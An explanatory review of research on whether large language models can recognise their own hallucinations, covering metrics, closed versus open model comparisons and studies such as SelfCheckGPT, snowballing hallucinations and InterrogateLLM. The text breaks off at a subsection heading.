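# Self-detection of hallucinations by language models, and the gap between closed and open models

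## What self-detection is and how it is measured

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact, and it reads as fluently as a true one. In self-detection, a model identifies its own hallucinations using only what it learned in training, without a search tool or reference documents. A chatbot that did this reliably could withdraw or flag an error before anyone acted on it. Some models may be much better at this than others. A widely repeated 2023 result from a test called HaluEval suggests that closed commercial models, whose developers keep the parameters private, outperform smaller open chat models, which anyone can download.

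Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a simple example of a hallucination in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. Because the three answers differ, anyone who compared them could have told that at least two were wrong without knowing the real date.

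Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserve the term for confident errors, so "I'm not sure, but maybe 3 July" would not count. Only 35% of the papers they audited define it that way. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, compare a model's output with its training data instead of with the world. Their example is a model whose training text ends in September 2023 and which names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. That answer has been false since the Paris games of 2024, but they would not call it a hallucination. It still misleads the reader, which is a reason to use a broader definition that includes any falsehood a model presents as fact. However, a model has almost no chance of noticing some of these falsehoods without outside information.

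*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes factuality hallucinations, which are errors about the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which are errors against a supplied document. Crediting Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone is a factuality error. If a passage places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region and a model writes "mountain ranges" in its summary, that is a faithfulness error. An answer can be true but unfaithful, as when a document states that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars and the model answers "Paris". Checking an answer against a document mostly takes careful reading. Self-detection concerns factuality errors, where the model has only its memory to check against.

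### Internal knowledge, and why a model might reject its own answer

That memory is the model's internal knowledge, meaning whatever it can produce from its parameters alone. Parameters are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts. Most of the knowledge comes from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Huang and colleagues describe the pretrained model as a machine for completing text. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it on pairs of instructions and good responses, then use reinforcement learning to favour the kinds of response people prefer.

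Models learn some facts much better than others during pretraining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that, in a simplified setting, a pretrained model's hallucination rate on arbitrary facts should be roughly at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get roughly 20% or more wrong. National capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

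It is hard to determine what a model knows because a wrong answer does not prove that the model lacks the right one. Kim and colleagues count knowledge as accessible if rewording the question, or changing how the model samples its words, can produce the correct answer without a hint. *Inside-Out* (2025) uses a measure that does not depend on the model's written answer. It pairs a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question and counts how often the model's internal score ranks the correct one higher. By this measure, a model can know an answer perfectly and still almost never write it, even over a very large number of attempts.

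Such a gap is one reason why a model might reject a statement it has just produced. The other is that producing and judging are different tasks, even with the same parameters. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) describes one model working in two modes, which differ only in the prompt. As a generator, it assigns a probability p_G(y | x) to each possible response y to a prompt x. As a validator, it takes one response at a time and gives a probability p_V(v = 1 | x, y) that the response is valid. The validator can give many responses a high probability, whereas the generator has to divide a total probability of one among all of them.

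Suppose a model has no information about Kalai's birthday and has not learned to decline such questions. When asked for the date, it has to name one, and each date has a probability of about 1 in 365. If it writes "3 July" and is then asked in a fresh prompt whether Kalai's birthday is 3 July, it should answer "almost certainly not", even with no further information. But a low probability of writing an answer is only weak evidence that the answer is false. A model asked to name a French river might give the Seine a probability of only 20%, because the Loire and the Rhône are also good answers, and still give a probability near 100% that the Seine is a French river.

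Kalai and colleagues turn the link between the two tasks into an inequality:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

The left side is the share of the model's own outputs that are errors. The term err_iiv is the model's error rate on an "is it valid?" test. The test is half valid texts and half random errors, and a text passes if the model's probability for it exceeds 1/|E|. V is the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but erroneous ones, so for birthdays the fraction |V| / |E| is tiny. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration that is normally small after pretraining. Roughly, then, a pretrained model's error rate on the test is at most half its error rate when generating text. This result is encouraging for self-detection but limited, because the test uses random errors. A model's own errors are falsehoods to which it assigned enough probability to generate them, so they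 should be the hardest for it to reject.

### Four ways to put the question

The simplest test is to show the model a statement and ask whether it is true. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, set a standard wording. The prompt gives a question, a proposed answer, and then two lettered options, True and False. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses whole passages instead of single answers and adds a third option, "Uncertain".

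In a second format, the model answers a question and then judges its own answer. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) starts from a simple version and counts how often the model approves what it wrote. This measures consistency rather than truth, since a model that approves every answer it gives is perfectly consistent but catches no errors. Kadavath and colleagues use the same prompt whether the model is judging its own answer or someone else's. A language model usually has no explicit way to tell which words are its own, so the two formats differ only in where the answer came from.

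Researchers can also ask for a probability instead of a verdict. Kadavath and colleagues use P(True), the probability that the model assigns to the option "True". They also use P(IK), for "I know", which the model estimates before it proposes an answer. To train a model to estimate P(IK), they sampled 30 answers to each question and used the share of correct ones as the target, so 20 correct answers gave a target of two thirds. A chatbot can also write "I am 70% sure", which researchers can use without access to the model's internal probabilities.

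The last format lets the model abstain, either by declining to answer or by responding "I don't know". Bang and colleagues generate 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia, which is almost certainly in every model's training text, and report how often a model abstains, how often its attempted answers are wrong, and how often it is correct overall. GPT-4o abstained on 4% of the questions, got 45% of the rest wrong and was correct on 53% of the total. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, abstained on 83%, got 48% of the rest wrong and was correct on 9% of the total. The two models would look nearly equal if only the error rate on attempted answers were reported.

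Scores in this format depend heavily on how refusals are scored. Plain accuracy counts a refusal as a failure, so guessing can only raise the score. Kalai and colleagues point out that on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than its GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini answers nearly everything and is wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini abstains more and makes far fewer errors. They propose announcing a credit t for abstaining, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. The same incentive can be created by giving 0 for abstaining and deducting a penalty L = t / (1 − t) for each error, so a credit of 75% is equivalent to a penalty of three points.

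Partial credit can also be misleading. Qiu and colleagues give half a point for "Uncertain". On their English passages about real subjects, GPT5.4 scored 71.3% and GPT5-Mini 65.3%, but GPT5-Mini answered "Uncertain" 56% of the time. GPT5-Mini was right on about 84% of the passages it did judge, compared with about 75% for GPT5.4, though GPT5-Mini may have judged only the easier passages.

### Whose falsehoods

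A strict test of self-detection needs errors that the model itself made in ordinary use. Qiu and colleagues note that these natural hallucinations are relatively infrequent and unpredictable, vary from model to model, and are expensive to annotate. Some test builders provoke errors instead. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a review of detection tests, describes one test that withholds the text needed to answer its questions. This produces more genuine errors but over-represents one kind of error.

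An easier method is to have a model write falsehoods on purpose. Qiu and colleagues instructed models from several families to alter chosen words in true passages, for instance by attributing an event to the wrong person, shifting a date or inventing a detail. In one passage, the operating system of Samsung's televisions changes from Tizen to webOS, which belongs to its competitor LG. Because the researchers know which words changed, every item is already labeled. But a falsehood written on instruction may be one the model would rate as implausible, and the text around it remains free of errors.

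Models found planted errors much more easily than natural ones in *DetailVerifyBench* (2026), which tests whether they can find the wrong words in long image captions. Gemini-3-Pro-Preview scored 0.64 out of 1 on planted errors and 0.10 on natural ones, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.45 and 0.07. Captions require a model to look at a picture, so the size of the gap may not carry over to facts recalled from memory. The ranking of the models seems to change less than their scores. *DetailVerifyBench* reports this for captions, and Qiu and colleagues report strong correlations, across 14 models, between their results and the detection of natural errors. Tests with planted errors can therefore rank models fairly well while giving a poor estimate of how many of its real errors a model would catch.

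Many tests use another model's errors. *Zero-Resource Hallucination Prevention for Large Language Models* (2023) notes that models differ in background knowledge, so one can spot an error that another misses. Kadavath and colleagues also found that models of every size could more easily tell right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models. A strong model that catches a weak model's mistakes has shown that it knows more, but it may still miss its own. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) reports a similar problem with trained detectors. Detectors trained on a generic set of errors were much worse than those trained on data from a particular model at catching the mistakes that model made despite knowing the answer.

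### The measures

Suppose that a detector examines 100 false and 100 true statements and flags the ones it takes to be false. Recall is the share of the false statements that it flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of the true statements that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and accuracy the share of all 200 verdicts that are correct. Here are four imaginary detectors:

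| Detector | False statements flagged | True statements flagged | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wary | 95 | 45 | 95% | 45% | 68% | 75% |
| Even-handed | 75 | 25 | 75% | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| Trusting | 55 | 5 | 55% | 5% | 92% | 75% |
| Flags everything | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The wary detector raises 140 flags, of which 95 are correct, a precision of 68%. It also correctly passes 55 true statements, so 150 of its 200 verdicts are right. The trusting detector also gets 150 right, but it misses 45 false statements and almost never flags a true one. The two have the same accuracy, but a hospital or a search company would care which one it used. The detector in the bottom row has perfect recall but cannot tell true statements from false ones. It is an extreme case of answer bias, a tendency to give the same verdict whatever the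 statement. Recall cannot rule out this bias unless the false-alarm rate is reported with it. Psychologists combine recall and the false-alarm rate into a discrimination index that removes the bias.

Precision and accuracy also depend on the share of statements that are false. In most test sets half the statements are false, while a good chatbot's output is mostly true. If 100 of 1,000 statements are false and each detector keeps the same recall and false-alarm rate as before, the wary detector flags 500 statements, of which 95 are false, a precision of 19%. The trusting detector's precision falls to 55%. Its accuracy rises to 91%, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 90%.

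When a model gives probabilities, researchers can measure how well it ranks statements without choosing a cut-off. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher probability of being true than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Researchers measure calibration separately. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the statements are true, so that 70% of the statements it gives a 70% probability are true. Kadavath and colleagues sort predictions into ten equal groups and average the gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency of true statements in each group.

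A model can do well on calibration and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. If it answers "50%" to all 200 statements, its calibration is perfect but its AUROC is 0.5. If it gives 51% to every true statement and 49% to every false one, its calibration is very poor but its AUROC is 1, because a cut-off at 50% separates the true statements from the false ones perfectly. The Brier score penalises both faults by averaging the squared distance between each probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and always answering "50%" scores 0.25.

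### Closed and open models

A closed model is one whose developer keeps the parameters private, so people can use it only through the developer's service. An open model is one whose parameters anyone can download and inspect. Some publications, including the International AI Safety Report (2025), use the terms closed-weight and open-weight instead, because parameters are also called weights.

Outside researchers can run fewer tests on closed models than on open ones. Belikova and Rykov separate detectors that need only a model's text from those that read its internal signals, such as the probability of each word or the activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works. A probe is a detector of the second kind, a small classifier that learns to predict from the activations whether an answer is right. Outsiders can fit a probe only to an open model, so comparisons between open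 and closed models usually rely on what the models write.

They also tend to compare models that differ in more than openness. Among the 14 models that Qiu and colleagues tested on English passages, the closed Gemini3.1-Pro had the highest accuracy, 84.9%, while the open Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B had 54.8% and 53.8%, little better than chance. But those two open models have only 8 billion parameters each, and Llama 3.1 dates from 2024. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which is larger and slightly newer than the Llama 3.1 model, reached 63.5%. That is a little above the 62.2% of HY3-Preview, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Tencent that the researchers class as closed. Withholding a model's parameters does not make it more accurate, but closed models tend to be larger, newer and trained on bigger budgets. Their developers seldom publish enough about these differences for an outsider to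 find a comparable open model.

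## The case that models can recognise their own false statements

On the optimistic view, a model often has the knowledge to reject a falsehood it has just written, and can use that knowledge when asked a separate question. The model may have committed to an answer too early or continued from an earlier mistake, and it may do better when its only task is to judge. If so, developers could catch many hallucinations by asking the model again, without giving it any new information.

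### Asking a model about its own answer

The idea that models can recognise their own false statements draws heavily on work by Kadavath and colleagues, who tested models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. Apart from one brief experiment, they used pretrained models that had not been trained as assistants. Each model answered trivia questions, sums, school mathematics problems and programming tasks, and filled in missing words in passages. The researchers recorded P(True), the probability the model assigned to its own answer being true.

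Answers to which the largest model gave a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. This gap in accuracy grew with model size, which is encouraging because larger models also wrote better answers, whose remaining errors might be harder to spot. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that models were improving faster at checking answers than at producing them.

The wording of the prompt had a large effect on the probabilities. Without examples from the same kind of task, P(True) was poorly calibrated. Its values tended to be near 50%, and on arithmetic almost every answer, right or wrong, got more than 50%. Even so, the largest model usually gave right answers a higher probability than wrong ones, and a plain true-or-false verdict would have hidden much of this ability. Adding examples mainly improved calibration and did much less for AUROC, which measures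 how well the probabilities rank right answers above wrong ones.

Showing the model several of its own attempts at a question also significantly improved its judgments of short answers, though it helped less with programs and long mathematical solutions. In one of the study's examples, the question is who was the third president of the United States, and the attempts are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington. The model is shown all five and then has to judge whether James Monroe is correct.

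One experiment in the same study is less favourable to the optimistic view. When the researchers replaced the last option in a set of multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. That model was good at comparing candidate answers but much worse at rejecting all of them, which a hallucination detector often has to do.

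The researchers trained the model to estimate P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer, by adding a new output and retraining the whole model on trivia questions. On new trivia questions, the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864. The skill carried over unevenly to other tasks, with an AUROC of 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.624 on school mathematics problems and 0.606 on filling in missing words. P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question.

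P(IK) seems to depend partly on what a particular model knows, and not only on how hard a question is for any model. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text. On 650 trivia questions that only model A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 46% and B's was 41%. On 826 questions that only B answered correctly, B's average was 48% and A's was 41%. If P(IK) reflected only difficulty, the two models should have had about the same average on each set. They differed, but only by five to seven percentage points, which is a small gap.

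The study has less evidence on chatbots, which have also gone through post-training. It includes one brief experiment with such a model, whose probabilities were badly calibrated because reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whichever responses earn the most reward. Dividing the model's raw scores by 2.5, which makes its probabilities less extreme, largely repaired the calibration on three tests. The researchers warned that heavier reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways this adjustment could not fix.

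### False claims that a chatbot rejects in a new conversation

A chatbot that has given a wrong answer often invents facts to support it. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. In a new conversation, GPT-4 correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9,677. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, call such claims snowballed hallucinations, since one error leads to another that the model would not otherwise make. When they presented the false claims separately, ChatGPT rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

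Their explanation is that the model commits to an answer in its first word. On these yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 opened with "Yes" or "No" about 96% of the time and ChatGPT about 98% of the time. Some questions need several steps of reasoning, which a model cannot carry out before it writes its first word, so it has to guess. The model then continues from that guess, and the most coherent continuation is an argument for it. On this account, the model makes the false supporting claim because it fits the guess, so the claim is weak evidence of what the model knows.

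The researchers wrote three sets of 500 questions, and the sets test quite different abilities:

- **Primes.** The model has to say whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime. All the numbers are, so a wrong answer usually comes with false factors. Checking them takes arithmetic.
- **Flights.** The prompt lists 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asks whether a series of flights connects two of them. None does, so a wrong answer includes a flight that does not exist or a break in the route. The model can check the route against the list in the prompt.
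- **Senators.** The model has to say whether any US senator represented a given state and attended a given college. None did, so a wrong answer names a real or supposed example. Checking it requires facts stored in training.

Only the senator questions test self-detection as defined in the previous section. In one case, GPT-4 named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who had attended the University of Pennsylvania. When asked separately about Hale's college, it correctly answered Bowdoin. In another case, it claimed that Willis Smith of North Carolina had attended Dartmouth. When asked again, it repeated the claim and added a graduation year.

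A year later, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) published a version of the study that added the open model Llama-2-70B-chat, which rejected 94% of its own false claims. The table shows the share of its own false claims that each model rejected.

| Question set | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama-2-70B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 396 of 410 (97%) | 417 of 442 (94%) | 474 of 487 (97%) |
| Primes | 125 of 339 (37%) | 346 of 374 (93%) | 215 of 248 (87%) |
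| Senators | 98 of 153 (64%) | 323 of 435 (74%) | 257 of 265 (97%) |
| Published average | 67% | 87% | 94% |

The well-known figures of 67% and 87% are therefore averages over three tasks, two of which have little to do with remembered facts. On the senator questions alone, GPT-4's lead over ChatGPT was smaller, and the open model did much better than either. The paper gives ChatGPT's senator result as 68.6% and uses that figure in the average, but 98 out of 153 is 64%. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test in March 2024, GPT-4 rejected 237 of 263 false claims about senators, or 90%.

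The models made these errors themselves while answering questions, which makes the study stronger evidence than tests with planted errors. Its serious weakness is that the researchers asked the models to check only false claims. Without a false-alarm rate, meaning how often the models reject true claims, the study can't rule out a bias towards answering "No". ChatGPT did not answer "No" to everything, since it accepted most of the false factors it had given for prime numbers, but we can't tell how much of Llama's 97% came from such a bias.

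A later study, *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), examines pipelines in which each AI agent uses the previous one's output and may build on its errors. The strongest model tested, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, had a detection rate of 87.0% at the first stage, but the study projects a rate of only about 60–65% by the fourth. Some of the experiments let the checker look up documents, so these figures may not measure internal knowledge. They do suggest that the best time to ask about a claim is before anything else depends on it.

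### Reasoning before the verdict

If a model answers wrongly because it commits to an answer too early, it should do better when it first writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought. Zhang and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to 500 questions about senators, and GPT-4's wrong answers fell from 435 to none, while ChatGPT's fell from 153 to none. This is some of the best evidence that the models already had the knowledge, because only the instruction had changed. It worked less well for Llama-2-70B-chat, which still got 200 of the questions wrong.

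Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, applied the same idea to detection. They used T-REx, a collection of 26,803 Wikipedia sentences linked to simple facts. Each fact has a subject, one of 41 relations, and an object, such as "Paul Mounsey", "place of birth" and "Scotland".

The model under test wrote its own test sentences. It first paraphrased each original sentence, keeping the object, to produce a true sentence such as "Paul Mounsey released NahooToo as his second album as a musician from Scotland." It then replaced only the object, following an instruction to write something false that seems true. In this example, it changed "Scotland" to "Ireland". The researchers checked 100 true and 100 false sentences from GPT-3.5 Turbo by hand and found that 99% of each set were true or false as intended.

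Finally, the same model answered "yes" or "no" to whether each sentence contained misinformation, using a prompt with ten worked examples. In one version it answered immediately, and in the other it first went through the sentence part by part, stating for instance that Mounsey is a Scottish musician. The closed models GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo judged the full set, while the open model Llama 3.1 70B judged a sample of 100 sentences per relation.

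| Model | Chain of thought | Recall | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | No | 21.9% | 85.1% | 34.9% | 59.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Yes | 58.2% | 83.8% | 68.7% | 73.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | No | 23.3% | 86.8% | 36.8% | 59.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Yes | 58.4% | 84.9% | 69.2% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 52.4% | 84.8% | 64.8% | 68.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | 68.5% | 89.2% | 77.5% | 78.9% |

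F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which is low if either is low. Half the sentences were false, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%.

Reasoning more than doubled the recall of both closed models. Their precision fell by less than two points, so the additional flags were about as accurate as the earlier ones. This fits Kadotani and colleagues' preferred explanation, that writing out the relevant facts helps a model use its stored knowledge when it gives its verdict. They do not report false-alarm rates, although recall and precision together imply them.

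Llama, the open model, had the highest recall with and without reasoning, the opposite of what the HaluEval result would suggest. But each model judged its own sentences, so Llama's falsehoods may have been easier to spot. GPT-4 Turbo barely improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is surprising if a stronger model has more knowledge to draw on. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, before Gemini3.1-Pro, which did best on the related test by Qiu and colleagues.

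Reasoning can also reveal a model's false beliefs. One true sentence stated that the Dodge Nitro, a compact car, was manufactured between 2007 and the 2012 model year. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote that the car was made from 2006 to 2011 and flagged the sentence as false. Kadotani and colleagues found a web page with the same earlier dates and suspect that similar text in the training data caused the error.

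#### Popular facts and obscure ones

Recall varied by topic. With chain of thought, GPT-3.5 Turbo detected more than 80% of the false sentences for some relations in geography and business, but less than 40% for relations about people and entertainment. In the group of topics with the highest recall, chain of thought raised recall from 40% to 80% and accuracy from 69% to 86%. In the group with the lowest, it raised recall from 9% to 32%, but the paper reports that accuracy fell from 52.5% to 22.0%. That is far worse than guessing and hard to reconcile with an overall accuracy of 73.5%. The paper does not explain the drop, which could be a mistake in the table.

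Kadotani and colleagues attribute the differences between topics to how much the model knows about each. They could not inspect the training data, so they used popularity as a stand-in, adding up a year of Wikipedia page views for each fact's subject and object. They then sorted the facts into 20 groups by popularity and compared each group's average popularity with its recall. The rank correlation was 0.574 (p = 0.008), where 1 would mean that recall rose with every step in popularity.

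This is moderate evidence that detection depends on stored knowledge. Averaging within groups removes much of the variation between individual facts, so popularity would predict the verdict on a single sentence less well than 0.574 suggests. In a second, more direct analysis, the researchers hid the object in each sentence, had GPT-3.5 Turbo fill the gap ten times, and grouped the facts by the number of correct attempts. Recall was higher for facts that the model got right more often.

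Both analyses support the conclusion that a model with chain of thought can detect a falsehood if it has learned enough about the subject. This condition may limit the practical use of self-detection, because models hallucinate most about obscure subjects, where by this account they are also least able to detect their own false statements.

#### Do prompted falsehoods resemble natural ones?

The study's title refers to a model's own hallucinations, but the model wrote the study's false sentences on instruction. Kadotani and colleagues argue that these prompted falsehoods are like hallucinations because both come from the same model's probabilities. They tested this with the sentences whose object they had hidden. Whenever GPT-3.5 Turbo filled the gap with a wrong word, they checked whether it had used the same word in the prompted falsehood. In one case, the right answer was Manhattan and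 the model wrote "Brooklyn" both times. For the median relation, the two words matched 3.17% of the time. That relation had 129 possible objects, so picking one at random would give a match 0.775% of the time.

The 3.17% match rate is about four times the rate expected by chance, so the natural and prompted errors resemble each other somewhat, but roughly 97% of the natural errors differed from the prompted ones. That alone does not refute the claim, because natural errors also differ from one another, as DeepSeek-V3's three dates for Adam Kalai's birthday did. Interpreting the match rate requires knowing how often two natural errors about the same fact match, which the paper does not report.

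The figure for chance is also too low, because it is based on all 129 objects being equally likely. If a model's natural errors about nationality and its prompted falsehoods were each spread evenly over the same ten well-known countries, the two would match 10% of the time even if the model chose them independently.

A more basic difference between the two kinds of error is that GPT-3.5 Turbo had the correct answer, "Scotland", in front of it when it wrote "Ireland". The test set therefore includes falsehoods about facts that the model would never get wrong by itself, and those should be the easiest to detect. The recall of 58.2% probably overstates the share of natural hallucinations that the same method would catch, as with the planted errors in *DetailVerifyBench*.

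### Comparing repeated answers

The consistency of a model's answers can also indicate what it knows, without the model having to judge whether they are true. When asked the same question repeatedly, a model should vary its answers less if it has learned the fact well than if it is inventing one. Kadavath and colleagues tried an early version of this in 2022 by sampling 200 answers to each question. The answers tended to vary less when the model knew the right one.

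In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) turned the idea into a detector for longer texts. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style articles, mostly about people. For each article, they had it write 20 more on the same subject at a higher temperature, which makes the choice of words more random. They then asked a model whether each of these 20 articles supported each sentence of the original. A "yes" counts as 0, a "no" as 1 and an unclear reply as 0.5, and the average is the sentence's hallucination score.

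Suppose a model says the capital of Australia is Canberra. In ten further samples it writes "Canberra" six times, "It's Canberra" three times and "Sydney" once. One of the ten samples fails to support the original answer, so the score is 0.1. Now suppose the model gives Kalai's birthday as 3 July, then gives ten other dates in ten further samples, all different. None supports 3 July, so the score is 1.

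Semantic entropy applies the same principle to the whole set of answers. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) sets out three steps: sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing, and calculate how widely the probability is spread over the groups. Two answers belong to the same group if each one implies the other. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) notes that a separate model, trained to recognise when one sentence follows from another, can do the grouping well. The entropy is

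H = − Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

where p(c) is the total probability of the answers in group c. It is zero if all the answers mean the same thing and rises as they spread out. With counts in place of the model's own probabilities, the ten samples about Australia form two groups, of nine and one, and the entropy is about 0.47. Had "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" counted as different answers, it would have been 1.30, and the model would have looked much less certain than it was. The ten different birthdays give 3.32, the highest value possible with ten samples.

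Human annotators in the study by Manakul and colleagues found errors in 73% of 1,908 sentences written by GPT-3. The researchers measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, where a random detector's score equals the share of false sentences, 73.0 out of 100. Their best method scored 93.4, compared with 87.5 for the best method based on the probabilities of GPT-3's own words. On the harder task of finding wholly false sentences in articles that were not complete inventions, their method scored 53.2 and a random detector scored 29.7.

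In the best version of the method, ChatGPT did the comparing, so GPT-3 was not strictly checking itself. The researchers therefore also had GPT-3 compare its own samples, using only four per article. Its scores for whole articles correlated at 0.73 with the human ratings, compared with 0.76 when ChatGPT judged the same number of samples. Most of the useful information thus came from the variation in GPT-3's answers, and the choice of judge added little. Replacing the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article raised the score for detecting false sentences only from 93.4 to 93.6, although it helped more with rating whole articles.

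Even when it works as intended, the method needs many times more computation than asking the question once, and it misses any error that the model repeats in every sample. It can also wrongly treat varied answers as a sign that the model doesn't know. Kadavath and colleagues found that the spread of answers became a worse guide on programming tasks as models grew, because the larger models wrote many different correct programs.

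### Asking back from the answer to the question

One can also check an answer by giving it back to the model and asking what the question was, instead of repeating the question. Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *InterrogateLLM* that a model should be able to recover the original question from a correct answer but not from an invented one. For example, a correct list of the actors in the 1995 film *Jumanji* should point to *Jumanji*, while a wrong list may suggest another film or none.

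The researchers' prompt contains a few example questions with answers. For the return step, they put each answer before its question and add the answer under test at the end. The model then writes five possible questions. Another program converts these and the original question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures how similar they are. If the average similarity is below 0.91, the method flags the answer as a hallucination.

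The researchers tested GPT-3, a closed model, and two open Llama 2 models on the casts of films and on the authors and publication dates of books. GPT-3 got 37% of the film questions wrong, and the smaller Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, got 87% wrong. When each model questioned itself to detect its own false statements, the AUROC on films was 0.82 for GPT-3, 0.82 for the smaller Llama 2 and 0.80 for the larger one. On books, it was 0.71 for GPT-3 and 0.76 and 0.77 for the two Llama 2 models.

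Each model was judging a different set of answers, so those figures don't show that the open models were at least as good at detecting errors. Yehuda and colleagues also had the models question one another. GPT-3 scored 0.83 on the smaller Llama model's answers about books, while that Llama model scored 0.76. GPT-3 also did better than either Llama model on GPT-3's own answers about books. The open models' errors were easier to find, at least on this subject. Combining all three models worked better still in many cases, and the 81% balanced accuracy in the paper's abstract comes from such a combination, not from self-detection.

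The method suits short factual questions best. *CHORD* (2026), which still uses it as a baseline for newer detectors, had to change the return step for programming and tool-use tasks by asking the model to reconstruct the user's aim instead of the exact question. Even with factual questions, an answer such as "1912" fits thousands of questions, so a correct answer may not lead back to the original question. A false answer can also lead back to the right question if the model associates the two in both directions. When a model adds one wrong actor to an otherwise correct cast, the list still points to the right film, so the method misses the error.

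## The case that models notice missing knowledge, not falsehood

On the opposing view, apparent self-detection is mostly detection of failed recall. A model that has learned nothing about a person has to guess their birthday, and a guess leaves traces such as low probabilities, answers that vary when the question is repeated, and unusual activations. A detector can pick up these traces without any information about whether the answer is true, so it should catch invented birthdays but miss falsehoods the model recalls as readily as facts.

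*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, by Cheang, Chan and colleagues, argues for this view in the most detail. It first appeared in October 2025, and a revised version followed in July 2026 in the conference proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

### Guesses and misplaced associations

Cheang and colleagues divide hallucinations into two kinds, one of which they call unassociated. For example, a model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston may complete the sentence "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", a plausible city that has little to do with her name.

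If a model completes a sentence about Barack Obama's birthplace with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu", it is drawing on something it really learned, because Obama's name and Chicago often occur together in training text. This is an associated hallucination. The paper says the same association can also produce a true statement, and gives the example that Obama studied in Chicago. That example is a mistake of the same kind, since he taught law there but studied elsewhere.

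To find errors of both kinds, the researchers gave 12,293 prompts to two open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3. Each prompt asked for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, and the researchers took the right answers from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They then ran each prompt again while blocking attention from the person's name. Attention carries information from earlier words to the place where the model predicts the next one.

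If the probability of "Chicago" falls from 90% to 5% when the model can no longer use Obama's name, the answer depended heavily on the name. If the probability of "Portland" is about 4% with or without Johnston's name, the name had little effect on that answer. The researchers measured the change across all possible next words with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as the difference between them increases. They classed a wrong answer as associated if its change exceeded the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

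Llama 3 gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. Associated hallucinations made up 16% of its errors and 14% of Mistral's. These shares depend on the researchers' threshold, which was an average over correct answers. Some correct answers must fall below that average, so a lower threshold would also have been reasonable, and more errors would then have counted as associated.

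#### How the model processes each kind

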